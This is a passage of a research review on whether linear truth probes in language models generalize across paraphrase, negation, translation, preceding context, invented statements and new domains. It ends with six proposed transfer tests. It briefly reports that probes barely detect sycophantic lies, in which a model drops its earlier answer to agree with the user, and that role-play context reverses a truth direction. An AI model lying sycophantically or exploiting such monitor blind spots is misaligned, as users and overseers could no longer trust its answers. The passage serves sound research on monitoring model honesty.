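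The regression also uses averages over whole datasets, so it shows that versions with higher perplexity have lower AUC, but not that the probe fails on the most unfamiliar statements within a version. Heavier typos both raise perplexity and destroy more information, so AUC could fall as perplexity rises even if familiarity had no effect.

Translation and negation fit the explanation less well. Translation hardly changed perplexity but lowered AUC considerably, so something else must matter, such as the language itself or errors by the translation program. Negation changed neither perplexity nor the AUC of the retrained probes, but it lowered the AUC of P(True). In earlier work, probes trained on plain statements had failed on negated ones. Haller and colleagues reasonably attribute that failure to the probes rather than the activations.

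The effect of model size is unclear too. With the non-linear probe on True-False, the slope was −0.43 for the 8-billion-parameter Llama and −1.53 for the 70-billion-parameter one. P(True) gave the opposite trend, with slopes of −0.64 and −0.37. A steeper slope also doesn't necessarily mean a larger drop in AUC, because the slope depends on how much perplexity rises. If the same typos lowered the AUC from 0.98 to 0.78 in both models, but raised perplexity by 40 in the smaller model and 20 in the larger one, the larger model's slope would be twice as steep.

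A flat line doesn't prove that a model is robust, because a probe that never worked also produces one. The researchers left the smallest Llama out of their size comparison because its AUC started at only 0.59. The linear probe's slope of 0.00 for Gemma 3 4B on all four datasets may have a similar cause.

Natural paraphrases would be a fairer test of shallow knowledge, but Haller and colleagues note that they are hard to produce automatically. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) used three kinds of paraphrase, including translation into another language and back. In five models, a direction's AUC fell from at least 0.9997 on the original wording to between 0.52 and 0.59 on the paraphrases. However, the researchers had trained these models on wrong answers. They also applied the direction to the paraphrases without retraining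 it, so the activations may still have contained the information.

Paraphrasing has a smaller effect on a stronger model's overall mix of answers. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) sorted answers to TruthfulQA questions into three categories and compared the results for the original wording with a majority vote over paraphrases. For GPT-4.1, each category's share changed by at most 2.6 percentage points, though individual answers may have changed more than these shares show.

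### Text in front of the statement

The text before a statement can change while the statement's own wording stays the same, and some of that text should affect the verdict. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (Schouten, Bloem and colleagues, 2024) uses school science questions, such as when New York has its shortest days. The premises for that question are that New York is in the northern hemisphere and that December falls in the northern winter. They support the answer "December" and contradict "June".

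The researchers defined the premise effect as the probability the probe assigns to an answer after the premises minus the probability it assigns without them. They then replaced the premises with unrelated ones or random characters, and expressed the size of the resulting change as a multiple of the premise effect. The table gives averages for logistic regression probes on Llama 2 7B.

| Text before the answer | Probe trained without premises | Probe trained with premises |
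|---|---|---|
| Supporting premises | 0.78 | 0.92 |
| Supporting premises, described as incorrect | 0.59 | 0.60 |
| No premises | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Contradicting premises, described as incorrect | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| Contradicting premises | 0.24 | 0.10 |
| Change from unrelated premises, as a multiple of the premise effect | 0.90 | 0.58 |
| Change from random characters, as a multiple of the premise effect | 1.04 | 0.52 |

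Both probes responded to the premises in the right direction. But for the probe trained without premises, random characters changed the output about as much as real premises did. For the probe trained with premises, they had roughly half the effect of real premises. Supporting premises slightly raised the probability even when the text called them incorrect, perhaps because the model relies partly on its own knowledge that they are true.

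Gemma 3 27B, a newer and larger model, has a related problem. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026), Lampinen, Li and colleagues fitted a direction in the model that separated right from wrong answers to questions such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum. After a prompt announcing "opposite day" and a few examples of reversed answers, the wrong answers scored as more factual than the right ones. The researchers therefore added opposite-day prompts to the data used to fit the direction, to find one that did not simply follow the expected answer.

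They then inserted a prewritten conversation in which the model describes the spiritual power of chakras and finally calls itself a god. The new direction still worked for general science questions, but it reversed for questions about the subject of the conversation. The effect was much weaker when the context was a story clearly presented as science fiction. One explanation is that the activations reflect what is true for the role the model is playing. A probe checked only on general facts could therefore seem reliable while misclassifying answers about the subject of the conversation.

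*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* found that adding even a neutral instruction, "Is the following correct?", made the truth directions for simple facts almost perpendicular to those found without it. The instruction also helped some probes generalize. With it, probes trained on two-step arithmetic separated true from false factual statements with an average AUC of 0.96.

### One truth direction or several

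Bao and colleagues trained probes on plain statements and tested them on negated ones across six topics. The probes failed on all six topics in Llama 2 7B, but worked on four in Llama 3.1 8B and all six in the instruction-trained Llama 3.1 70B. The researchers conclude that more capable models have a more consistent truth direction. However, they counted any AUC above 0.5, which is chance level, as a success.

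The choice of layer may explain some of the failures. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* trained probes on plain statements about cities and tested them on negated ones at every layer of Llama 3.1 8B. The AUC was close to zero in layers 4 to 10, but the probes worked well by the middle layers. At layer 12, which Bao and colleagues used for this model, a signal that reverses when "not" is added was about as strong as one that doesn't.

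Bao and colleagues also applied probes to statements joined by "and" or "or". In Llama 3.1 8B, the AUC was above 0.5 on every topic, though statements with "or" were harder on three of them. In a more practical test, the model wrote 20 answers to each of a set of trivia questions, and 55.3% of the answers were correct. A probe trained on simple statements accepted 80.3% of the answers, and 64.1% of those were correct. It therefore kept about 93% of the right answers but rejected only about 35% of the wrong ones.

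In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) looked beyond changes in wording and tested probes across five kinds of truth: definitions, facts, logic, fiction and ethics. In Llama 3.3 70B, a probe trained on any one of these domains worked well on the other four. But these probes did little better than guessing at detecting sycophantic lies, in which the model abandons its earlier answer to agree with the user. A probe trained on all the domains together worked on all of them.

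Ying and colleagues argue that two datasets can share a truth direction even if a probe trained on one fails on the other. Suppose one number in the activations, a, is higher for every true statement, while another, b, is higher for true statements in the first dataset and for false ones in the second. A probe trained on the first dataset may use a + b and fail on the second, where the two cancel. A probe trained on both datasets will use a alone.

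Training a probe on every kind of statement doesn't prove that a shared direction exists either. The probe weighs thousands of numbers, so it could combine a separate detector for each kind. The transfer among the five kinds of truth is better evidence, because each probe worked on kinds it wasn't trained on.

The model may not use a shared direction when it answers. Pushing the activations along domain-specific directions made the model more confident in correct answers, but pushing them along the general direction slightly lowered performance. Yu, Bulusu and colleagues (2025), in *From Directions to Cones*, also found that several directions could each reverse a model's yes-or-no answers.

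Measuring the angle between two probes cannot replace testing them in new domains. Ordinary cosine similarity explained 56% of the variation in transfer between domains, because it gives activations that hardly vary as much weight as the rest. Weighting the activations by how they vary in the test data raised this to 98%.

The arguments for a shared truth feature and for shallow knowledge are partly compatible. The shared feature appears mostly in well-formed sentences, while the largest losses after retraining involve broken or translated text. A model could have a general way of representing truth and still often fail to compute it from text that is hard to read. The studies so far support this explanation more strongly than the claim that the knowledge itself depends on exact phrasing.

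### Statements that are neither true nor false

Suppose a probe detects only whether a statement contradicts something the model has learned. It would separate "The city of Lomé is in Togo" from "The city of Lomé is in France". But it would classify "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate" as true, because the places are invented and the statement contradicts nothing the model has learned. A probe that detects only whether the model has learned something that supports a statement would classify the same sentence as false. Tests that use only true and false statements can't distinguish these two probes.

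*The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* used such invented statements about cities, medicines and word meanings to test 16 models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Ordinary probes often confidently labeled the statements true or false, even with a procedure that let the probes abstain when uncertain. Asking the models directly was also unreliable because they tended to overuse one answer. For example, Qwen 2.5 14B chose "false" too often.

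The paper's own method trains three probes, one each to separate true, false, and "neither" statements from the rest, and converts their scores into three probabilities. It reads every token in the statement instead of only the last. It transferred to new topics better than the other probes did. Its directions for "true" and "false" were not exact opposites, so a low score for "false" can't substitute for a high score for "true".

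Invented names are unusual strings, so a "neither" probe might detect only strange words. In *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) added familiar fiction, such as the claim that the city of Bikini Bottom is in the Pacific Ocean. They also matched some of the invented statements to the fictional ones on surface statistics.

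In one test, researchers put 100 invented or fictional statements in a prompt, then asked the model whether a real fact was true, false or neither. Across 21 models, often more than half of the facts previously judged true lost that verdict, and the share was generally higher after invented statements than after fictional ones. Retraining a probe with these statements labeled as true also tended to change its verdicts more when the statements were invented. Part of the effect in the prompt test may arise because a long list of nonsense makes "neither" seem like the expected answer.

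### A minimum set of transfer tests

These results suggest six tests for any probe that is supposed to detect truth:

1. **Paraphrases.** Use natural rewordings and have people confirm that each one keeps its meaning. Report the AUC of both the moved and the retrained probe, and retrain the wording-only classifier on each new version too.
2. **Negation.** Move the probe from plain to negated statements at several layers, because a single layer can give a misleading result. An AUC near zero means that the probe has learned something that reverses with "not".
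3. **Translation.** Score each language separately. *Fair Fact-Checking* (2026) measures how many of the claims judged correctly in English are still judged correctly in another language. If a model judges 80 claims correctly in English and 60 of those in French, its consistency is 75%. Simple agreement between the languages would also reward claims it gets wrong in both.
4. **Context.** Put relevant, unrelated and meaningless text before the statements. Only the relevant text should change the verdict much. If the probe will monitor conversations, include questions about their subject as well as general facts.
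5. **Neither.** Include invented statements and familiar fiction, and report how often the probe confidently calls them true or false.
6. **A new domain.** Leave one topic or kind of truth out of the training data entirely, and test the probe on it.
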